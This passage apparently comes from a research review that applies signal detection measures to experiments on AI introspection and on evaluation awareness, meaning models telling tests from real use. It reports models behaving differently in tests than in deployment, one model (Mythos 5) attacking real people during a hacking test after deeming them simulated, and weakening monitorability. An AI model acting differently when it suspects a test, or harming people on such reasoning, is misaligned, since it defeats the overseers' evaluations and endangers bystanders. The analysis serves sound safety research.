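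Lindsey tested 50 words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. It gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. With 10 successes in 50 and the log-linear correction, d' is 1.76 and c is +1.70. An observer with the same sensitivity and no bias would detect 81% of injections but give false alarms on 19% of control trials. The low success rate therefore reflects a very cautious criterion as well as limited sensitivity.

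Both numbers are rough. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, 100 trials could still produce no false alarms, and d' would be only 1.04. If it were 1 in 10,000, d' would be 2.88. The 20% is also only an approximate hit rate, because a "yes" that named the wrong concept counted as a failure, while any "yes" on a control trial would have counted as a false alarm. This scoring understates detection, but choosing the best layer and strength after seeing the results overstates it.

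### When the signal also moves the criterion

The formula for d' assumes that the model uses the same criterion on trials with and without an injection. That assumption is doubtful here, because an injection changes the computation that produces the answer and might make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. The hit rate would then rise while the false-alarm rate stayed the same, so d' would overstate the model's sensitivity.

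Lindsey tested whether injection makes the model more likely to say "yes" in general by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". The share of "yes" answers did not rise. But counting answers can miss a general shift toward "yes" when "no" is already much more likely. Suppose an injection adds 3 to the log-odds of "yes" over "no" on every question. If the log-odds are normally −2 for the question about injected thoughts, the probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 73%. If they are normally −12 for a question whose answer is obviously "no", the probability rises only from 0.0006% to 0.01%.

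Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured the margins instead, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They added a concept vector to the hidden states of one sentence and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. They repeated the injection with factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In the strongest case, the margin rose by 3.19 on the question about injection and by 3.22 on the factual questions. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average.

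The yes/no result in this model therefore comes entirely from a general shift in its answers. Subtracting the model's usual margin would have given it an accuracy of 97.3% in the strongest case. But the usual margin was −3.96, so even in that case the average margin stayed below zero, which means it still favored "no".

The same model did far better on forced choice. Hahami and colleagues showed it ten sentences and injected a vector into one of them, testing each sentence as the altered one. They wrote the start of the model's reply, up to the point where it would give the number of the sentence containing the thought, and took the most probable number as its answer. With the injection at an early layer, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. On the usual assumptions for ten options, that corresponds to a d' of about 2.9. When they showed it two sentences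 and injected the vector into both at different strengths, the model picked the one with the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, a d' of about 1.35. A general shift towards "yes" can't produce either result, because the model had to choose between sentences.

These figures come from the best settings, and accuracy fell to chance for injections at later layers. The tests also don't show what the model was responding to. In the layer just after the injection, all 32 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, shifted towards the altered sentence, so the model might name any sentence that stands out, whatever the question. A tester could check this by keeping the injection and asking which sentence is the most important. If the model chose the altered sentence again, its success would not be specific to detecting injections.

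In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) gave both comparisons to six models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. Peak accuracy generally rose with size, and the smallest model was at or below chance. Training the smallest model to locate injections raised its average accuracy on ten sentences from 9.6% to 60.6%. Its average on the comparison of strengths, which it had not been trained on, rose from 30.2% to at most 52.2%. This is close to chance, so it is weak evidence that the model had learned a general skill.

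### Open models that rarely give false alarms

Several larger open models behave more like Claude. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that read both images and text. When shown a blank grey image, Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought on 44.7% of trials with an injection and on 3 of 972 trials without one. It never reported an injected thought when the researchers injected a random vector of the same relative strength.

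In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect a change in 53.9% of its coherent replies, and Llama 3.1 405B did so in 31.7%. Neither model gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

Lederman and Mahowald's control questions were harder than Lindsey's because they resembled the original prompt. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as one into itself, so Lederman and Mahowald concentrated on settings where this didn't happen. In one of those settings, Qwen still affirmed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below the rate for the original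 question, so a general tendency to affirm strange claims seems to explain part of the effect, but not all of it.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed the vector before asking the question, so that it could not directly push the model towards an answer. Its effects remained only in the hidden states of the earlier conversation, which the model reuses as it continues. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

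The injection hardly affected questions with obvious answers. But on questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it shifted the probability by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, this shift was larger than the one on the question about injection.

The table converts these results into sensitivity (d') and criterion, using the correction where there were no false alarms. The conversion assumes that the injection does not itself move the criterion. If it does, the d' values may be too high.

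| Model and condition | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, told about injections | 20% | 0 of 100 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Opus 4.1, asked only whether it is experiencing anything unusual | 42% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B, grey image | 44.7% | 0.3% | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer | 53.9% | 0 of 30 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, no document | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
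| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.2 | 1.3 |

The document made Qwen2.5-Coder more likely to say "yes" and also raised its d', meaning it distinguished the two kinds of trial better. Opus 4.1 said "yes" more often when asked the vaguer question, but distinguished the two kinds of trial less well.

### Where the caution comes from

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the cautious criterion to post-training. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the false alarms disappeared only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

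The researchers found features (directions in the post-trained Gemma's internal activity) that promote "no" by default. An injection activates many other features in earlier layers, and these suppress the default. When the researchers prevented that suppression, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

Macar and colleagues also removed the direction in the hidden states that controls refusals. At a moderate injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. They describe this as revealing a hidden ability, but a change of criterion might explain most of it. The new rates give a d' of 1.8 and a criterion c of 0.6. If the true original false-alarm rate was 0.1%, d' was already 1.8 or 1.9, and only c changed, falling from 2.2 to 0.6.

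Training a single vector that is always added to the model's activity had a larger effect, raising detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without any false alarms. A hit rate of at least 75% with a false-alarm rate of at most 1% corresponds to a d' of at least 3.0.

Macar and colleagues also have evidence that injecting a vector does more than push the model towards answering "yes". They took pairs of concepts that the model detected easily and injected the difference between their vectors in each direction. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions led the model to report an injection. If a vector only pushed the answer along a single line towards "yes", its opposite would push the answer towards "no".

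### Sham runs, matched disturbances and a null result

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no such ability in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. The study did not inject concepts. It altered part of a model's computation while the model read an ordinary test question, for example by setting hidden values to zero, and asked whether anything had changed. Two controls matter most:

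- A sham run uses the same test question and asks the same thing about changes, but alters nothing.
- A matched disturbance adds a random vector, scaled until it changes the next-token probabilities as much as the real intervention does. It tests whether the model responds to the particular change or to any disruption. Matching only the vector's length would usually make the control too weak.

The matching succeeded for Qwen2.5-7B, but for Mistral-7B the random vector had about 40% too much effect. For the other six models, Ferrara used a vector of fixed length.

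For two of the models, Ferrara collected 11,216 pairs of real and sham runs. The answers had an AUC of 0.5007. With so many pairs, even this tiny difference from 0.5 was statistically significant, so the size of the effect is more informative than its significance. An equivalence test bounds that size by testing two hypotheses, that the AUC is at least 0.5 + δ and that it is at most 0.5 − δ. If both are rejected, we can conclude that the AUC is within δ of chance. The smallest δ for which both were rejected at the 5% level was 0.0011.

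This bound is tight partly because the answers hardly varied. About two thirds of the pairs come from Qwen2.5-7B, which answered "no change" on every readable trial in a smaller comparison of all eight models. In that comparison, Mistral-7B reported a change on 95% of the altered runs and 90% of the sham runs. The equivalence test shows that the answers are useless for detecting the change, but it can't show that the evidence behind the answers is useless too. The bound also depends on dropping unreadable replies, since counting them as reports of no change would move d' from +0.004 to −0.12.

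Other measures on Qwen2.5-7B gave very different results:

| What Ferrara measured | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to whether anything changed | AUC 0.500 | 0.5 |
| The confidence the model stated in that answer | AUC 0.647 (0.572 to 0.723) | 0.5 |
| A linear probe at the altered layer | 95.8% correct | 50% |
| The same kind of probe four and eight layers later | 48 of 48 correct | 50% |
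| The answer after training on this task | 200 of 200 correct | 50% |

The trained version was tested on random vectors that were not used in its training, so the test can detect the ability in a model that has it. The trained version's d' of 5.15 is the highest value the study's correction allows with 100 trials of each kind.

The probes are less conclusive about where the information is lost, because they used hidden states averaged over the whole prompt, while the model computes its answer from the last position. A probe on that position alone would show whether the information reaches it.

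The confidence result is the clearest case of graded evidence accompanying a constant answer. Qwen answered "no change" every time, but its average confidence was 0.86 on sham runs and 0.62 on altered ones. A disturbance might lower its confidence in any answer, however, so this result needs the same control with factual questions that overturned the yes/no result in Llama. The difference was also the largest of eight estimates, and Ferrara did not correct for that.

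Several models reported a change about as often on the altered runs as on the sham runs, but more often on runs with a random vector. GLM-4-9B reported one on 6.7% of the altered runs, 4.5% of the sham runs and 38% of the random-vector runs. Its d' for random-vector runs against sham runs was about 1.4. Ferrara attributes this pattern to disturbance in general, not to access to the altered object.

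### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from studies making different kinds of changes. Ferrara's interventions did not represent a concept, and the models in other studies also responded weakly to meaningless vectors. Lindsey had to make random vectors much stronger before Opus 4.1 claimed to detect any, and then it did so on 9 of 100 trials. In Qwen2.5-Coder, random noise of the same size as a concept vector had almost no effect on the answer.

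Model size matters too, but it does not predict the results well. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got 88.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the rates of correct answers on trials with and without an injection) from the same model by adding their explanatory document. The same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A null result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

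The best layer for injecting a vector depends on which positions in the text receive it. Llama-3.1-8B located altered sentences only when the injection came in the first few layers, probably because later layers had to carry the information from the sentence to the answer. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected at the positions where Gemma writes its reply, so the information didn't have to move between positions, and detection worked best when the injection came about 60% of the way through the network.

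The range of useful strengths is narrow. Gemma usually failed to detect vectors with 10% of the length of its hidden state and did best at 20%. At 40% or more, its replies could stop following the required format, and it often described the concept as an object in the blank image.

Gemma's reports can change with context even when the injection stays the same. Putting an unrelated object in the image reduced its detection rate from 44.7% to 15.3%. With a reworded prompt and no injection, it claimed an injected thought for 93% of ordinary pictures and offered associations such as "temptation" for an apple.

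### Noticing a disturbance and reading a state

A model that correctly answers "yes" when asked whether its internal state was changed may have detected only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues tested this with a foil, a prompt that tells the model it is obsessed with some concept. The prompt makes the model's state unusual but, unlike an injection, doesn't alter its hidden states directly. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both passed the ordinary test, but they often labelled these trials as injections.

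Neither of the two original labels fits a trial with a manipulated prompt well, so the researchers added a third option for a manipulated prompt. The models still failed to separate the two kinds of manipulation. Llama mostly chose "injection" and Qwen mostly chose "nothing". Because these choices were so one-sided, the probabilities of the three options would be a fairer measure.

An injected vector makes related words more likely, so a model could detect a disturbance, say "yes", and then name the right concept without identifying it in its own state. Lederman and Mahowald argue for this account. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time, regardless of the injected concept. Qwen3-VL-8B, an image-reading model, reported 61% of injections but correctly detected and named only 3.3%. Macar and colleagues found that detection and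 naming depend on largely separate parts of the network.

Gemma 3 27B's results are harder to explain this way. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used the same injection and asked the model either about injected thoughts or for the first word that came to mind. It named the concept on 31.3% of trials with the first question and 3.3% with the second, so the vector's ordinary effect on the next word can't account for most of the correct names. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could also recover the injected concept from the probabilities Qwen2.5-Coder assigned to a list of nine concepts. Under the best prompt, those probabilities carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which concept was injected, although the model never identified two of the nine.

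Lindsey also tested whether a model consults its earlier internal state without being asked to. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended if Lindsey had also injected the vector for "bread" into its hidden states before that point. Its answer therefore depended on a hidden state from before the reply as well as the visible text.

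None of these tests shows that a model represents its own states as states. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could reliably detect injections by printing "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state vector is unusually long. A tester could check whether a model relies on such a rule by lengthening the vector without injecting a concept, and by injecting a concept without changing the vector's length.

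## Whether a model can tell a test from real use

Developers test a model before release to predict how it will behave afterwards. If the model can tell a test from real use, the prediction may be wrong. The model may behave better during a test because it recognises it as one, or worse because it infers that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Researchers call the ability to tell the two apart evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this ability from a model's tendency to consider, unprompted, that it may be in a test and to act on that.

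Many published figures are counts of how often a model writes that it may be in a test. Such a count measures what the model reports, but it gives little evidence of whether the model can tell a test from real use unless the tester also counts how often the model writes the same thing in real use.

### Suspicion in tests and in real use

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes that it may be in a test in 96% of test runs. What this hit rate means depends on the false-alarm rate, for which the table gives two possible values:

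| Suspicion in tests | Suspicion in real use | d' | c | Share of suspicious cases that are tests, if half of all cases are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 90% | 0.47 | −1.52 | 52% |
| 96% | 5% | 3.40 | −0.05 | 95% |

In the first row, the model suspects a test in almost every case, so its suspicion is very weak evidence that it is being tested. In the second row, the same 96% reflects excellent discrimination.

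OpenAI has measured how often models say they are in a test, both during tests and in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in a test of whether an agent respects warnings with the same models in similar real situations. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Any pairing of rates from these two ranges gives a d' between 0.90 and 2.67.

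The models' suspicion therefore tracks the difference between the two samples. But d' here is based only on what the models wrote, so it misses any recognition they left unstated. The tests and real cases were also only approximately matched, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

Some false alarms, in which a model mentions a test during real use, have ordinary causes. A reply in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* mentions tool errors and files that someone has edited since the model last read them.

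Recognising a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. All six OpenAI models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly identified the test's purpose, and in 22.8% of runs where they thought it tested resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because a model that mistakes a warning for a planted instruction will ignore it.

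Harder cases might have caused both the wrong guesses and the failures, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed the prompt. Telling the model only that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect. Telling it the right purpose and telling it a wrong one shifted success substantially in opposite directions. A high AUC for separating tests from real use would therefore not predict whether or how a model's behaviour differs between them.

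A false alarm can also have serious consequences. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, as it had in the original incident, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The reasoning and the direct answers are both reports, and they disagreed, so neither can be taken as the measure of what the model can tell apart.

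Other statements about new models are harder to interpret. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. This could mean better discrimination, a laxer criterion or tests that are easier to spot. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, covered in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, warns that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, but this warning is not a measurement of unreported discrimination. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system. This finding concerns oversight in general and gives no figure for discrimination or report.

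### Asking models to sort transcripts

A more direct method is to show a model transcripts of tests and of real use and ask which is which. In *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) tested nine leading models this way on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to Li and colleagues, the highest AUC in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives the human benchmark as about 0.92. Under the usual assumption of normal distributions, the overall figures correspond to a d_a of 1.3 for the best model and 2.0 for people. The model scores measure discrimination through the models' answers.

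Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, using a fifth of the transcripts to find the best combination. A transcript's score is the share of those questions that the model answers with "test". The collection had 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Across 12 models, the AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of three companies did best. These values may be slightly too high because they include the transcripts used to choose the questions.

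The raw answers would have been a poor guide. GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of the transcripts from two benchmarks as tests when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked about their origin. The two questions aren't equivalent, since a benchmark can consist of practical tasks, but a tester who asked only one of them could have reported either a very low or a very high rate.

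False alarms were also common. In a separate experiment, six models answered two questions about real coding sessions, and on average about half of their answers were "test".

That experiment revealed another confound, which is the model that produced the session. Sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.41, compared with 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models, and every judge rated the Claude sessions as the most like real use. Differences between models explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, mostly through writing style. If the real-use transcripts in a collection come mainly from Claude, every judge will therefore seem better at spotting tests than it is. Li and colleagues recommend taking real-use transcripts from the same model family as the model under test.

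### How the question creates suspicion

Asking a model whether a transcript is a test may make it more likely to answer "test". Li and colleagues use the AUC because an effect that is equal for all transcripts leaves their order unchanged. They acknowledge that the AUC would not correct for an uneven effect. For example, the question might increase the likelihood of a "test" answer more for ambiguous real conversations than for obvious tests.

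A push toward answering "test" can lower the AUC even if it affects test and real-use transcripts equally, unless the tester can use the margin instead of the score. Five questions allow only six different scores, so if most answers become "test", many transcripts of both kinds will tie at five out of five.

Li and colleagues treat the result of a direct question as an upper bound on what a model would recognise spontaneously. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. The hidden states may contain more information than the result shows, because the readout can lose some of it.

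### Probes and training checkpoints

Probes avoid the effect of the question because a tester can record the hidden states at the end of a transcript, before any mention of tests.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tried this on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). The prompts in each pair set the same task but presented it differently, for example by telling the model that it was talking to "a real user" or to "an AI evaluator". They averaged the difference between the model's hidden states for the two prompts to get a direction. They then used each text's position along that direction to separate 100 real chats from 100 prompts in an honesty test called MASK, and repeated this with ten samples.

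The probe's AUC was above 0.7 at the best layer in every model. This measures discrimination, but choosing the best layer inflates the result, and several layers scored below chance. In the largest model, the AUC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance in later ones. The probe may have picked up something simple in those early layers, such as wording or length. Random directions, used as a control, did worse, but that comparison can't rule out a simple cue.

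The same models rarely wrote anything about being in a test. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate 3,000 replies from each model to MASK prompts, and at least 93.9% showed no sign of awareness. The ratings hardly correlated with the probe's scores (below 0.19 in every model and layer), so they conclude that the internal distinction doesn't necessarily predict what a model says. That conclusion is weaker than it looks because every prompt in the comparison came from a test and nearly every rating was zero, which left little variation to correlate. Rating replies to real chats as well would give a fairer comparison and supply the missing false-alarm rate.

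Heidari and colleagues also followed two versions of Olmo 3 through training. The table gives the share of replies with any sign of awareness:

| Training stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After training to reason | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The probe could already separate tests from chats in the base models. It did better after supervised fine-tuning and about equally well at later stages. The probe directions at the last three stages were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. In the 32B model, the share of replies in which the model voiced awareness of being tested rose from 3.8% to 6.1% at the last stage. A model can therefore report tests more often even when the probe separates them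 from chats about equally well. A model that writes out its reasoning may have more chances to mention a test.

Steering along the direction raised the average suspicion rating, on a scale from 0 to 3, by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B and by 0.2 to 0.7 points in the two Olmo models. But the direction came from prompts that mention evaluators, so adding it may only make the model more likely to mention them. Heidari and colleagues also steered only replies to test prompts. If steering raised suspicion just as much in real chats, it would be lowering the model's threshold for reporting a test rather than improving its ability to tell tests from real use.

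Directions of this kind don't always work across benchmarks. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used hidden states to predict when a model would write a particular marker. The best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.661 over four benchmarks, while directions built from contrasting prompts had medians of 0.45 to 0.56. One of those directions scored 0.931 on a single benchmark, so testing on that benchmark alone would have overstated how well it predicts the marker.

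### Recognising a test or recognising its format

Benchmark questions tend to follow fixed templates, often with lettered options, while people write to chatbots more freely. A probe trained to tell benchmarks from real chats could learn only this difference in format. Devbunova tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by varying format and purpose separately. A language model rewrote real requests in benchmark style, as multiple-choice questions or structured problems. The conversational test items were opening lines from dialogues used to test reasoning.

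| Training of the probe | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, conversational | Real requests, conversational | Real requests, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first and third kinds | 98.8% called tests | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe seems nearly perfect on the two kinds of prompt it was trained on. But with equal numbers of all four kinds, its hit rate is 49.4% and its false-alarm rate 47.3%, for a d' of 0.05, because it had learned the format. Rewriting real requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the template mattered more than the tone.

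The evidence is thin for Devbunova's conclusion that the second probe learned the underlying concept. The held-out items came from the same four sources as the training items, so the probe could succeed by recognising the sources. It also classified none of the 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests. By Devbunova's account, probes in an earlier study by Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had consistently flagged safety benchmarks. Probes that supposedly detect the same thing therefore produced opposite results on similar material.

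Telling a test from real use is difficult partly because whether a request is a test depends on who sent it and why, whereas a careful reader can find a contradiction in the text itself. An evaluator and a user could send the same words, and then no observer could tell the two apart. The model has to rely on cues, so a tester needs to find out which cues it uses and whether they still work on unfamiliar tests and conversations.

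### A design that separates the explanations

Replayed conversations make good foils because they share their wording with real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, kept everything up to a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. The models showed evaluation awareness about as often in these replays as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. Similar rates of awareness don't prove that a model can't distinguish a replay from the original, because it may do so without any visible sign. A direct measurement could combine replays with Devbunova's crossed formats:

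1. Collect tests and real conversations on the same topics, from several sources of each kind, with all replies written by the model under test. Put every item into both a conversational and a benchmark format, and rewrite both kinds in the same way so that the rewriting gives nothing away.
2. Add a replay of each real conversation. If the model can separate replays from originals that match up to the last message, the cue must come from what the test environment adds, such as an inconsistent tool response.
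3. Record the hidden states at the end of each item, before any question. Train probes on some sources and test them on sources left out entirely, with a separate AUC for each format. Compare them with a classifier that sees only the words, as with any probe.
4. In separate conversations, ask whether the item was a test and whether it was real use, and record both margins. Asking in both directions separates a lean towards "yes" from a lean towards "test".
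5. Repeat some runs with a remark about tests placed before the item, and apply the probes from step 3 without retraining them. If the remark moves both kinds of item equally along the probe's direction, it has shifted only the starting point. If it changes the AUC, suspicion has altered the discrimination itself.
6. Let the model carry out the original tasks without any question about tests, and count how often it voices suspicion in tests and in real use.

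If the probe's AUC is high within each format but falls to chance on new sources, the probe has learned to recognise particular collections. If the AUC stays high on new sources while the model's outputs mention suspicion of a test equally often in tests and in real use, the model distinguishes the two without reporting the difference.
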